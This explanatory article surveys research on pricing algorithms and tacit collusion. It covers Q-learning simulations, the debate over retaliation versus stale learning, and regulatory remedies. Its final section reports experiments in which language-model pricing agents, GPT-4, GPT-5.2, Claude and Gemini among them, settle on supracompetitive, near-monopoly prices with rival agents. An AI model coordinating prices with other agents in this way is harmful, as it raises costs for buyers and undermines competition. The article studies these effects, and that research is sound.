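# Regulating pricing algorithms that learn and adapt to the rules

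## What is a learning pricing algorithm, and what is tacit collusion?

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a seller's prices, usually without a person approving each change. Airlines and hotels have used such programs for decades, and they have since spread to ordinary retail through online marketplaces. *Overcoming the Current Knowledge Gap of Algorithmic "Collusion"* (Nazzini and Henderson, 2024) cites a 2017 European Commission inquiry which found that most online retailers track their competitors' online prices, two thirds of them with software. It also cites a 2016 study that identified 500 sellers using automated pricing among those selling Amazon's 1,641 best-selling products.

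Some pricing algorithms revise how they set prices as results come in. Economists and competition authorities worry that when several rivals use such software, prices may settle above the competitive level even though nobody at the firms has agreed to anything. Proposed remedies range from limits on data to financial penalties, and all of them must contend with software that keeps adjusting after the rule takes effect.

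### Fixed rules and learning

The simpler kind of pricing software follows rules that a person wrote. A seller on Amazon can set the built-in tool to undercut the current holder of the "Buy Box" (the prominent purchase button on a product page) by a fixed amount until the seller wins the box or the price reaches a set minimum. Other rules change prices based on the seller's own sales or the time of day. RepricerExpress, a commercial tool, has a "sleep mode" that returns prices to a preset maximum overnight to try to end price wars with other undercutting programs. Fixed rules can therefore raise prices as well as lower them, but a regulator who reads the rules knows how the program will respond later.

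A learning pricing algorithm is software that sets prices and changes how it sets them based on the profits its past prices earned. Nazzini and Henderson put the commercial products Feedvisor and WisePricer in this group, and list several others, including Informed.co, that offer both learning and rule-based tools. Vendors rarely disclose their methods, but authorities have begun to distinguish between the two kinds. When Turkey's Competition Board cleared an automated pricing tool for sellers on an online marketplace, it noted that the tool was rule-based and did not learn, according to Erdem & Erdem's *Competition Law Bulletin* (2026).

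### A market with two sellers

To say that a price is too high one needs a benchmark, and researchers can compute one exactly only in a market they have built themselves. The usual choice is the one in Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the paper that set off much of the current research. Two sellers each make a product at a cost of 1 per unit. Both products have quality 2. Buyers may also buy nothing, an outside option with value 0. A differentiation parameter of 0.25 describes how far the two products differ in buyers' eyes (at 0 they would be perfect substitutes). If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 gets this share of the buyers:

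share₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

The 1 at the end stands for the buyers who walk away. Economists call this logit demand. Seller 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × share₁, counting the whole pool of buyers as one unit.

The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone, if the market meets only once. A seller that raises its price slightly earns more on each buyer who stays and loses the margin on each buyer who leaves. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, works out where the two effects balance:

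price = 1 + 0.25 ÷ (1 − the seller's own share)

When both sellers charge the same price, the formula gives a competitive price of about 1.473. The monopoly price is the price that maximises the sellers' combined profit. A single owner of both products would not mind a buyer switching from one to the other, so the formula for the monopoly price uses the products' combined share instead of each product's own share, which raises the solution to about 1.925. Any price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive.

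| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Shares | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 47% and 47% | 0.223 and 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 36% and 36% | 0.337 and 0.337 |
| 1.925 | 1.473 | 13% and 78% | 0.118 and 0.368 |
| 1.662 | 1.925 | 62% and 22% | 0.412 and 0.201 |

When the sellers all raise their prices from the competitive to the monopoly level, each seller's profit increases by half, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% to 27%.

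Studies of pricing algorithms mostly report their results on a scale between these two outcomes. The profit gain index is

(average profit per seller − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223)

so that 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit. It needs some care in reading. Profit hardly changes near the monopoly price, which means that sellers who both charge 1.70, halfway between the two benchmark prices, already score about 0.71. Some authors, Garra for one, apply the same formula to prices instead, and on that version the same market scores 0.50. Zero is also a little blurred. Calvano and colleagues let their programs choose among 15 prices, none of them exactly 1.473, and sellers at the nearest available price score either −0.02 or 0.12, depending on which side of the true value they land.

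### Undercutting, and the threat that can deter it

Suppose both sellers charge 1.925. Seller 1 could earn more today by cutting its price to about 1.662, its most profitable response. This would raise its share from 36% to 62% and its profit from 0.337 to 0.412. The rival's profit would fall to 0.201, less than it would earn under ordinary competition. If the sellers competed only once, both would expect to be undercut, and the high price would not last.

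But sellers usually compete repeatedly. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains collusion by how a firm's price today affects its rivals' prices tomorrow. A reward and punishment scheme is a pricing strategy that responds to a rival's price cut with low prices for a while and then returns to high ones. In the harshest version, which is easier to calculate, prices never return to the high level. Each seller charges 1.925 as long as both have always done so, and charges 1.473 permanently after any cut.

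Under that threat, the seller that cuts gains 0.4117 − 0.3375 = 0.0742 now. From the next round on it loses 0.3375 − 0.2229 = 0.1146 every round. How much the later losses count depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit a round from now. The losses add up to 0.1146 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 0.1146 × δ/(1 − δ). The cut does not pay if

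0.0742 ≤ 0.1146 × δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues put the threshold for strategies of this kind at about 40%. A milder threat needs more patience. If the sellers spend a single round at the competitive price and then go back to 1.925, the cheater's loss is only 0.1146 × δ, and δ has to be at least 0.65.

Neither figure is hard for software to meet. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, mention a report that by 2018 the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes, and money ten minutes from now is worth practically the same as money now. Getting to the high price is harder. If a seller raises its price to 1.925 while its rival stays at 1.473, its profit falls from 0.223 to 0.118. Patience doesn't guarantee the high price either. As Bichler and colleagues point out, patient players can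 sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game, including charging the competitive price for ever.

People solve this problem most reliably by talking. In explicit collusion, firms agree directly with each other on a price or on how much to produce. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects the others to respond to price cuts. In both cases, a firm weighs the same gain from undercutting its rivals against the same loss if they retaliate.

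High prices alone do not prove collusion. Harrington gives the example of a government price floor, which keeps prices up without any collusion. Programs that have learned badly can also overcharge. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about an earlier simulation in which software restricted output even though it had no memory of past prices and so could not punish anyone. A high profit gain index does not prove collusion either. In the round where seller 1 undercuts at 1.662, the two sellers' average profit gives an index of about 0.73, although seller 1 is taking the other's customers. The cause of high prices matters to a regulator because a remedy that disables punishment will do little about prices that never depended on it.

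Competition law has trouble with tacit collusion because courts mostly ask how firms arrived at their prices. US courts read the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, as requiring an agreement, and Harrington observes that successful plaintiffs have almost always had evidence of overt communication. He imagines two managers who each buy a learning algorithm. Neither knows that the other has bought one, and neither understands how the software works. Prices and profits rise, and both managers keep the software. An investigator would find no messages between them and no common plan, and Harrington concludes that current US law permits the result. This gap seemed tolerable while economists thought tacit collusion was very difficult for human managers. European enforcers may have more room because the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", and an EU official quoted by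 MLex, a regulatory news service, said that enforcers need not prove an "agreement" as such. An article from the American Antitrust Institute (2025) reports no consensus yet on whether existing antitrust law can deal with collusion by autonomous algorithms.

### How Q-learning works

Harrington assumed that software could arrive at such pricing by itself. Calvano and colleagues tested this assumption in simulations and found that programs using Q-learning, a method Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, could do so. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and updates it after every round. In the pricing experiments, the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the last round, and the action is the program's next price, one of 15 between about 1.43 and 1.97. The table therefore has 225 rows, one for each pair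 of prices, and 15 columns, one for each possible next price, for a total of 3,375 cells. The reward used in each update is the program's profit from that round.

Each cell holds an estimate of all the profit, discounted, that will follow if the program charges that price in that situation and chooses the best-looking price from then on. In each round the program finds the row for the current situation, picks a price, collects the profit, and sees which pair of prices comes next. Then it revises the one cell it has just used:

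new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × highest Q in row s′ ]

Here s is the situation, a is the price chosen, π is the profit and s′ is the new situation. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new result gets against the old estimate. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95 in the same market, and an example can use the same values.

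Suppose both sellers charged 1.925 last round, and the program now tries 1.662 while its rival stays at 1.925. (Neither price is exactly on the 15-price grid, but the arithmetic is the same.) The program earns a profit of 0.412, the most it can earn against a rival charging 1.925. Suppose also that the cell for this choice held 5.50 beforehand, and that the highest value in the next row, "own price 1.662, rival's price 1.925", is 4.70. That value is low because the rival has tended to answer such cuts with low prices of its own. The bracket comes to 0.412 + 0.95 × 4.70 = 4.877, and the new entry is 0.9 × 5.50 + 0.1 × 4.877 = 5.438.

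The estimated value of undercutting has gone down, even though the program just had the most profitable round it could have had. Nobody told it about punishment, and it has no model of its rival. The estimate fell because of the forward-looking term, the 4.70. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) traces collusion among Q-learners to this term. In its account, a price cut leads to a situation in which competition tends to break out, and the low value of that situation lowers the estimated value of the cut. If δ is 0, the term disappears and the program compares only immediate profits, which are higher for undercutting (0.412 against 0.337).

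A program that always picked the highest entry in the row might never discover what the other prices earn, so programs also explore, which means trying prices that do not look best. Usually, a program picks a price at random with some probability and the best-looking price otherwise. In these experiments, that probability starts at 1 and decays. At the decay rate that Conjeaud and colleagues use, it is still about 37% after 100,000 rounds and falls below 1% by 500,000.

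Watkins designed Q-learning for a single learner in an environment with fixed probabilities, where the table converges on the right values if the learner explores enough. A market doesn't meet that condition when the rival is also learning, because the profit from any given price shifts as the rival's table changes. No theorem guarantees that two Q-learners will converge. Nearly all of them did in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, but only after hundreds of thousands of rounds.

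Bichler and colleagues caution that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Researchers favour it because a few parameters with clear economic meanings fully describe it, and because more powerful systems share its basic design. It is best taken as an example of how trial and error can lead to high prices, but it does not establish whether commercial software would reach them, or how quickly.

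### What a new rule changes

The table also helps show how regulation affects such a program. A ban on using rivals' prices limits what the program observes, so a table with 225 rows shrinks to 15 if only the seller's own last price may define the situation. A limit on price increases closes off some columns in some rows. A penalty for high prices changes what the program earns, and therefore the π in the update. Even a rule that applies to only one seller affects the other, whose profits depend on what the first one charges.

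The program keeps updating in all of these cases. Re-learning is the change in an algorithm's pricing as it gathers new data under a changed rule. It takes time because the table still holds estimates from before the change. With a learning rate of 0.1, an old estimate keeps almost half its weight after seven more visits to its cell and about a tenth after 22. Cells that the program seldom visits can stay out of date far longer, and each update also uses an entry from another row that may be just as outdated.

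Prices shortly after a rule begins can therefore differ a good deal from prices once the programs have adjusted. Calvano and colleagues ran an experiment that gives an idea of the gap, though it changed the opponent rather than the rules. They took trained programs with an average profit gain of 85%, paired each with a rival it had never faced, and switched exploration off. The profit gain fell to about 20%, then climbed again. It settled somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the time the programs' first round of learning had taken. A regulator who had measured prices only in the early rounds would have concluded that the collusion was mostly gone.

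## How do Q-learning algorithms arrive at high prices?

The programs in that experiment had trained in pairs and settled at prices well above the competitive level before they were matched with new rivals. Economists broadly accept that this happens in simulations, but they disagree about what keeps the prices high. The programs may have learned that a price cut brings retaliation, or they may have stopped learning before they discovered that a price cut would be more profitable.

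### The simulations behind the 85% profit gain

Calvano and colleagues spaced the 15 available prices evenly, about 0.04 apart. Each cell of the algorithm's Q-table started with the discounted profit that its price would earn if the rival chose prices at random forever.

Learning depends on two settings, the learning rate α and β, which controls how quickly exploration fades. In round t, the program picks a random price with probability e^(−βt). Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of each setting, with α between 0.025 and 0.25 and β up to 0.00002, and ran 1,000 sessions for every combination. Random exploration alone reaches each cell about four times when exploration fades fastest and about 450 times when it fades slowest. A session counted as finished once neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 consecutive rounds. This took from about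 400,000 rounds to several million, with an average of 850,000 when α and β were in the middle of their ranges.

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across the whole range of settings. Prices almost always ended above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price. The team looked more closely at one combination (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), where the average gain was 85%. Identical programs in identical markets still reached different outcomes. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions and on two different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices kept cycling, usually between two pairs.

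The team then changed the market or the programs, one feature at a time.

| Change | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two equal sellers) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.5 | 76% |
| One seller's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, smaller swings | 80% |
| Demand varies at random, larger swings | 70% |
| Products are perfect substitutes | above 77% |
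| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

Adding sellers lowers profits partly because it makes learning harder. The table has 3,375 cells with two sellers, about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When three programs explored more and had a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose to nearly 75%. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common with two sellers and almost never appeared with four or more, although in some later experiments people did about as well as the programs.

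Unequal costs also hindered collusion less than economists would expect. Sellers with different costs have to settle on how to divide the profits as well as on a general price level, which should be difficult without communicating. The programs managed to do both, and the division favoured the less efficient seller. This lowered total profit, which is highest when the low-cost seller expands and the high-cost seller shrinks, so part of the fall in the index reflects the division rather than lower prices.

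If retaliation keeps these prices high, they should fall when the programs cannot retaliate or give little weight to future profits. Calvano and colleagues tested both cases. With a discount factor of 0.35, too low for the threat of permanent competition to deter a cut from the monopoly price, the profit gain fell to 16%, not far above the 12% that rounding alone can produce. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, also earned only slightly more than rounding would explain. Contrary to the retaliation explanation, the profit gain rose slightly again as the discount factor fell further. The team suspects that a lower discount factor also changes how fast the programs learn.

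### The forced price cut

The high prices disappear when the programs lack memory or patience, which suggests retaliation but doesn't show it happening. Calvano and colleagues therefore provoked it after training, when both programs were charging their usual prices. In round 1, they made one program charge the price that would earn it the most against its rival's current price. From round 2 onwards, both programs chose their own prices again.

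The rival cut its price in round 2. The program that had been forced to cut first also kept its price low, although the rival's last observed price was still high. Both prices then rose again, usually returning to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. They stayed above the competitive level throughout, so the punishment was milder than it could have been.

The team repeated this with price cuts of every size. The table shows sessions in which both programs had settled at a price of 1.78, one of the most common outcomes. The round 2 prices are calculated from the average percentage changes that Calvano and colleagues report.

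| Forced price in round 1 | Same program's price in round 2 | Rival's price in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 1.66 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

Whatever the size of the cut, both programs charge roughly 1.55 in the next round. The last row matters most because the program drops from 1.74 to 1.55. If prices merely drifted back to their usual level after a disturbance, it would move up towards 1.78. The drop makes sense if the program has learned how its rival responds to a cut. The forced cut lowered the program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and at this starting price the cut failed to raise profit in at least 96% of sessions. Across learning settings, programs that cut their prices more sharply in response also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.76).

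No session produced the permanent price war that firms threaten in textbook models of collusion. Programs that explore will eventually cut a price by accident, and if that set off a permanent war, the pair would get stuck at low prices.

Calvano and colleagues also tested whether a different strategy could have earned more. They froze one program's table, calculated the best possible strategy against it, and compared that with the other program's strategy. In about half of the sessions, both programs were playing a best response at the prices they charged. Over all sessions, the average shortfall was 0.2% of discounted profit, often because the ideal price fell between two of the 15 available ones. The shortfall was larger, at just under 2%, in situations that the trained programs seldom reached.

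### Sellers that take turns

In these simulations, both sellers set their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, considers this unlikely for real pricing software and has two sellers take turns setting prices, in a market described by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole in 1988. The products are identical and cost nothing to make. At a price of p, the number of buyers is 1 − p. They all buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge the monopoly price of 0.5, each earns 0.125 a round.

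Klein's basic version allows seven prices, from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. Each program bases its choice only on its rival's current price, so its table has 49 cells. It can still retaliate, because the rival's price cut remains in force while the program chooses its response. Suppose both sellers charge 1/2 and one cuts its price to 1/3. That seller takes the whole market and earns 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. If its rival then cuts to 1/6, the first seller sells nothing in the next round. It earns 0.222 over the two rounds, less than the 0.25 it would have earned by keeping its price at 1/2.

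Klein ran 1,000 simulations of 500,000 rounds each. Even competitive sellers price above cost when they take turns, so the benchmark is a profit of 0.061 a round, which approximates the most competitive outcome in Maskin and Tirole's theory. In 667 runs, profits ended above that benchmark and neither program could have done better given what the other was doing. The sellers earned the full monopoly profit in 241 of those runs. Klein then forced one program to cut its price in each of these 241 runs. Prices fell further for a few rounds before jumping back to the monopoly level, and the program that made the cut lost money overall.

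With a finer set of 25 prices, the sellers instead undercut each other in small steps until one suddenly raised its price a long way, and then the undercutting began again. Economists call this an Edgeworth price cycle. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but both programs played a best response in almost none of the runs. Within a run, the same program always made the large increase and bore the cost of restarting the cycle, while its rival waited and earned about as much as under monopoly pricing, sometimes more. The program that made the increases could have earned more with another strategy but had not found it.

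The same learning method in the same market can therefore produce high prices protected by retaliation or high prices that depend partly on one seller's error, and which of these occurs can depend on how many prices are available. Calvano and colleagues have reservations about the turn-taking set-up, because real software can change prices very quickly and keeping a price fixed for two rounds may itself make coordination easier. Klein notes that his programs did no better than people did in a laboratory version of the same game.

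### Retaliation or failed learning?

A high price can survive because a program underestimates the profit from charging less, even if its rival poses no threat of retaliation. Suppose both sellers in the market with simultaneous pricing charge 1.925. If nothing changes, each earns a discounted profit of 0.3375 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 6.75. Early in training, when both programs were mostly choosing at random, one of them tried 1.662 a few times and did badly in the rounds that followed, so the value of 1.662 in its table is now 6.5. Because this is below 6.75 and the program no longer explores, it keeps charging 1.925 and never updates the estimate. If the rival would stay at 1.925 whatever happened, charging 1.662 forever would actually be worth 0.412 ÷ 0.05 = 8.24.

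An error that large would cost the program about 18% of the profit it could have made. The average shortfall in the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues was only 0.2%, so such errors can't have been common. Their results are less clear for the market in which a seller enters and leaves at random. Retaliation there was so mild that a price cut paid off in a sizeable fraction of cases, yet the profit gain was still nearly 60%, so the threat of retaliation can hardly explain all of it.

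den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, go further and argue that these simulations give no reason for alarm. They reduce the market to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. A program's table then has eight cells and only 16 strategies are possible, which makes it feasible to work out which pairs of strategies amount to a reward and punishment scheme. One example is to charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last round, and the low price otherwise. A seller that undercuts gains 0.030 at once, loses 0.115 in the next round when both prices are low, and then returns with its rival to the high price.

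The programs did not reliably learn schemes of this kind. A substantial part of the high prices came from pairs of strategies that contained no such scheme or were not best responses to each other. Den Boer and colleagues also show that strategies without collusion can produce the same price path after a forced cut, so a dip followed by a recovery does not prove punishment. They think a more sophisticated algorithm could certainly collude, but that Q-learning is a poor demonstration of this.

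Other critics changed how the programs learn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose work den Boer and colleagues summarise, had programs also update the cells for prices they had not charged, using what those prices would have earned. Prices then fell to the competitive level, as one would expect if stale estimates had kept them high. The program in the example above would calculate that 1.662 would have earned 0.412, and would keep raising the 6.5 estimate until undercutting looked attractive. A real seller would need a decent model of its customers to make this calculation.

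In reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, argues that the ordinary Q-learners in the study by Asker and co-authors explored mechanically, whereas those in earlier work explored randomly, which does lead programs to learn genuine collusion. The 2020 paper by Calvano and colleagues describes one way of exploring without randomness. If every cell starts at a very high value, the value of each price falls when the program first tries it, so the program moves on to the next. In that variant the programs learned to collude almost perfectly. Exploration clearly affects the outcome, but that result does not show whether retaliation kept prices high.

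Results also conflict on how the amount of exploration affects prices. Bichler and colleagues cite work by Abada and co-authors in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. Den Boer and colleagues report a similar conclusion from Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, who found that more sophisticated algorithms moved towards competitive prices. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues found that profits tended to be highest when exploration faded slowly, although they fell if it faded too slowly. If a lack of exploration were the main cause of high prices in their market, profits should have fallen as exploration increased.

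Removing the programs' memory is a cleaner test, and when Calvano and colleagues did this, prices were nearly competitive. But Bichler and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lambin in which Q-learning programs without memory still arrived at high prices. So in at least some settings, high prices do not require retaliation.

Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) challenge the forced price cut experiment most directly in *Beyond Human Intervention*. They trained 80 pairs of programs in the same market and reproduced the original result. Then they forced one program to raise its price for a round. A seller whose rival raises its price can gain customers by keeping its own price unchanged, but the other program cut its price, much as it had after a price cut. They also permanently fixed one program's price just above the competitive level. Its rival lowered its price, but not enough, and lost most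 of its customers. Grondin and colleagues suspect that the programs have learned to return to their usual prices after a shock, but have learned little about how the market works.

Their experiment weakens the idea that the programs punish on purpose, but the programs' responses still deter undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had already observed that their programs charge less for a while after any move away from the usual pair of prices, even when both sellers move at once. Those moves include price cuts, so a rival that learns from its profits will stop cutting. Buyers pay the high price whether or not the scheme looks intelligent. The evidence that undercutting was unprofitable is strong for the main experiment by Calvano and colleagues, but it doesn't justify assuming the same for other learning rules, finer price grids or programs without memory.

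### How long the learning takes

Even if the programs learn to collude, they may take too long for it to matter. At one price change every ten minutes, 850,000 rounds take about 16 years. Costs and competitors would change many times in that period, and the firm would spend much of it charging random prices.

High prices that take a long time to learn add little to the discounted profit that the programs in these simulations are meant to maximize. With a discount factor of 0.95, a unit of profit 100 rounds away is worth 0.006 today, and profit that arrives after 400,000 rounds is worth practically nothing. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* accordingly finds that Q-learning can reach collusive outcomes only on "timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". A firm that changes its prices every few minutes would have a discount factor much closer to 1. But Klein, as well as Calvano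 and colleagues, found that Q-learning works badly with such a discount factor, because each new profit then counts for very little against the old estimates. Grondin and colleagues illustrate the trade-off in a simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. After a million rounds, programs that stopped exploring early and settled for a worse outcome had collected about 17% more than programs that found the best outcome slowly.

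Calvano and colleagues respond that prices start to rise long before the programs finish learning, so consumers may face higher prices well before those 16 years are over. They add that a firm can first train its software in a simulation, where a whole session takes a few seconds of computing time.

It is uncertain how much of that training would carry over to a real market. Calvano and colleagues plot how profits recovered over 40,000 rounds after trained programs met unfamiliar rivals. At ten minutes a round, that is about nine months, which is slow but no longer absurd. However, those programs were tested in exactly the same market they had trained in. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, in a 2022 study that both den Boer and colleagues and Bichler and colleagues cite, found that collusion broke down when they moved trained programs to a different market.

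A firm could also train its algorithm on records of real prices. Grondin and colleagues replaced Q-learning's table with a neural network and trained it on 4,000 past observations of an established seller, together with up to 400 recent ones. The network adapted to that seller very quickly, but it exploited the seller when its reward depended only on its own profit. When the researchers also rewarded it for the rival's success, it kept profits high for both. Training on past data removes much of the delay in learning, but a program whose designer rewards it for helping a competitor has not learned to collude on its own.

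The delay is therefore a good reason to doubt that plain Q-learning, starting untrained, would raise prices in a live shop. This argument is much weaker for software trained before deployment, and for financial markets, where programs can interact millions of times within days.

### Why the cause matters for a remedy

A ban on using rivals' past prices would remove the information that a program needs to retaliate. This might bring prices close to the competitive level, as happened with the memoryless programs of Calvano and colleagues. But it could also leave prices high, since Lambin's memoryless programs reached high prices without watching their rivals. Both studies trained these programs without memory from the beginning, so neither shows what happens when programs that already charge high prices lose access to rivals' past prices and have to learn again.

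A rule aimed at bad learning might require sellers to experiment more, which could correct the stale estimates that keep some programs from undercutting. But in the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, more experimentation mostly helped the programs collude, so the same rule could raise prices.

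## Do language models and other pricing algorithms behave the same way?

A large language model, a program trained on text to answer written instructions, can raise prices without the hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice that plain Q-learning needs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put such models in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Prices settled above the competitive level within 300 rounds, or about two days at one price change every ten minutes.

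### Two sets of instructions

In each round, the model receives a text prompt with the seller's goal, the cost per unit, and up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices and the seller's own sales and profits. The model writes down plans and insights, which go into the next prompt because it has no other memory, and then sets a price. Nobody gives it the demand formula or tells it that its competitor is also a program.

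Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt. In both, they told the model to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. In P1, they added that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In P2, they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times for 300 rounds in late 2023 and early 2024, using GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller.

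Over the last 50 rounds, sellers with P2 charged 1.689 on average and earned about 0.286 each, a profit gain of about 55%. With P1, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked whether a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the remark about selling more did not give the model new information.

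Newer models also overcharge, but by very different amounts. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 runs with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit gain was about 43%. If two sellers both charged a steady 1.79, their profit gain would be almost 90%, so prices must have varied considerably between sellers, rounds or runs. Garra repeated both the P1 and P2 runs with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same gap between the prompts at a lower level, with 76% of P1 runs but only 29% of P2 runs ending above the competitive price.

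In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest models of four companies in a market with four sellers. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the possible profit gain, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. The GPT model captured none of it because its prices drifted above the monopoly price, where so many buyers leave that the sellers earn less.

### Planting a plan

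The agents' written plans reveal more about their behaviour than a Q-table does, but the reasons they state may not determine the price. Fish and colleagues tested whether changing the plan changes the price. They rewound all 42 GPT-4 runs to each of rounds 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and had the model choose its price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the new price was on average 0.039 higher than the original. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The insights were erased in both cases, so their absence cannot explain both results.

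The plans therefore affect prices, but the effect is small, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars.

Retaliation also looks weak. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, agents with P1 charged about 0.01 less in the next round, and agents with P2 hardly reacted. If the rival kept its price down, the P1 agents' response would grow to about 0.02. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925, one cuts to 1.825, and the other gradually drops to 1.905. The seller that cut first sees its profit rise from 0.337 to 0.371, so such a mild response would not deter it. These are averages over ordinary rounds, and a larger cut might provoke a stronger response. But the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues responded to even small cuts with much larger ones. Prices among language models may be high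 more because the agents seldom try undercutting than because they would be punished for it.

### When the agents differ

Competing firms will rarely use the same model with the same prompt. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied one difference between sellers at a time in the same two-seller market. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each pairing. A line in the prompt set each agent's patience, with a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for impatient ones.

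| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one can see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
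| Patient agents on a larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

The agent that could not see its rival's prices tended to keep its own price unchanged. In one typical run it held its price at 1.60, while its better-informed rival first tested whether it would follow a price increase, then gave up and settled at 1.55. Model size made little difference to the final price, though the unequal pair took more than twice as long to reach it. The pairings with Q-learning ran for only a thousand rounds, a tiny fraction of the time Q-learning normally takes, so the 8% reflects the start of the program's adjustment to its new rival and is weak evidence of where prices would end up.

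Keppo and colleagues also report that the price rise falls to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five, but they measure both against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers enter, so the rise is about 23% with four sellers and 15% with five when measured against the correct competitive price for each market. Three sellers charged 2.00 on average, which is the monopoly price in a three-seller market.

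A check with another model, GPT-5-mini, makes the collusion look less fragile than the paper's title suggests. Two patient agents charged 2.31. The average price fell to 2.00 with an impatient rival and to 2.09 with unequal data, but both prices were still above the monopoly price of 1.925. The pair at 2.31 was colluding poorly, since two sellers who both charge that much earn about 0.24 each, hardly more than the 0.223 they would earn under competition.

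Lee found no general benefit from mixing models either. Markets that combined Gemini with another model were more collusive than the single-model markets they drew on, because Gemini opened at the highest price and held it. Markets with Claude were less collusive, but only the market with one seller per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in mixed markets because they priced a few cents below it and it seldom cut its price in response. Fish and colleagues found something similar when a P1 agent competed with a P2 agent. Both charged more than the competitive price, and the P1 agent charged more than the P2 agent but earned less. A regulator who encourages firms to use different software might lower prices, but could just as well introduce a price leader.

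### Learners that ignore their rivals

Much simpler programs can also reach high prices. A bandit algorithm keeps a running average of what each price has earned and ignores rivals' prices. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) analyses two such programs that choose between a high and a low price. They cannot punish each other, because neither has any information that the other exists.

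Whether two pricing programs learn to charge a high price depends on how often they choose the same price in the same round, which Douglas and colleagues call synchronicity. In the two-seller market, if the programs always move together, the high (monopoly) price earns 0.337 and the low (competitive) price earns 0.223, so both programs learn to choose the high one. If the rival instead chooses independently, picking each price half the time, the high price earns (0.337 + 0.118) ÷ 2 = 0.228 on average and the low price earns (0.368 + 0.223) ÷ 2 = 0.296. The low price also earns more if the rival mixes the two prices independently in any other proportion.

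Douglas and colleagues prove three results from this:

- If both programs keep choosing at random some of the time, high prices never last in the long run.
- If the randomness fades, high prices sometimes last, depending on the choices the programs happened to make early on.
- If the programs are identical and never choose at random, high prices always emerge, because the two make the same choice in every round.

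A small difference between the programs, for instance in how they break ties, may not be enough to prevent the last outcome.

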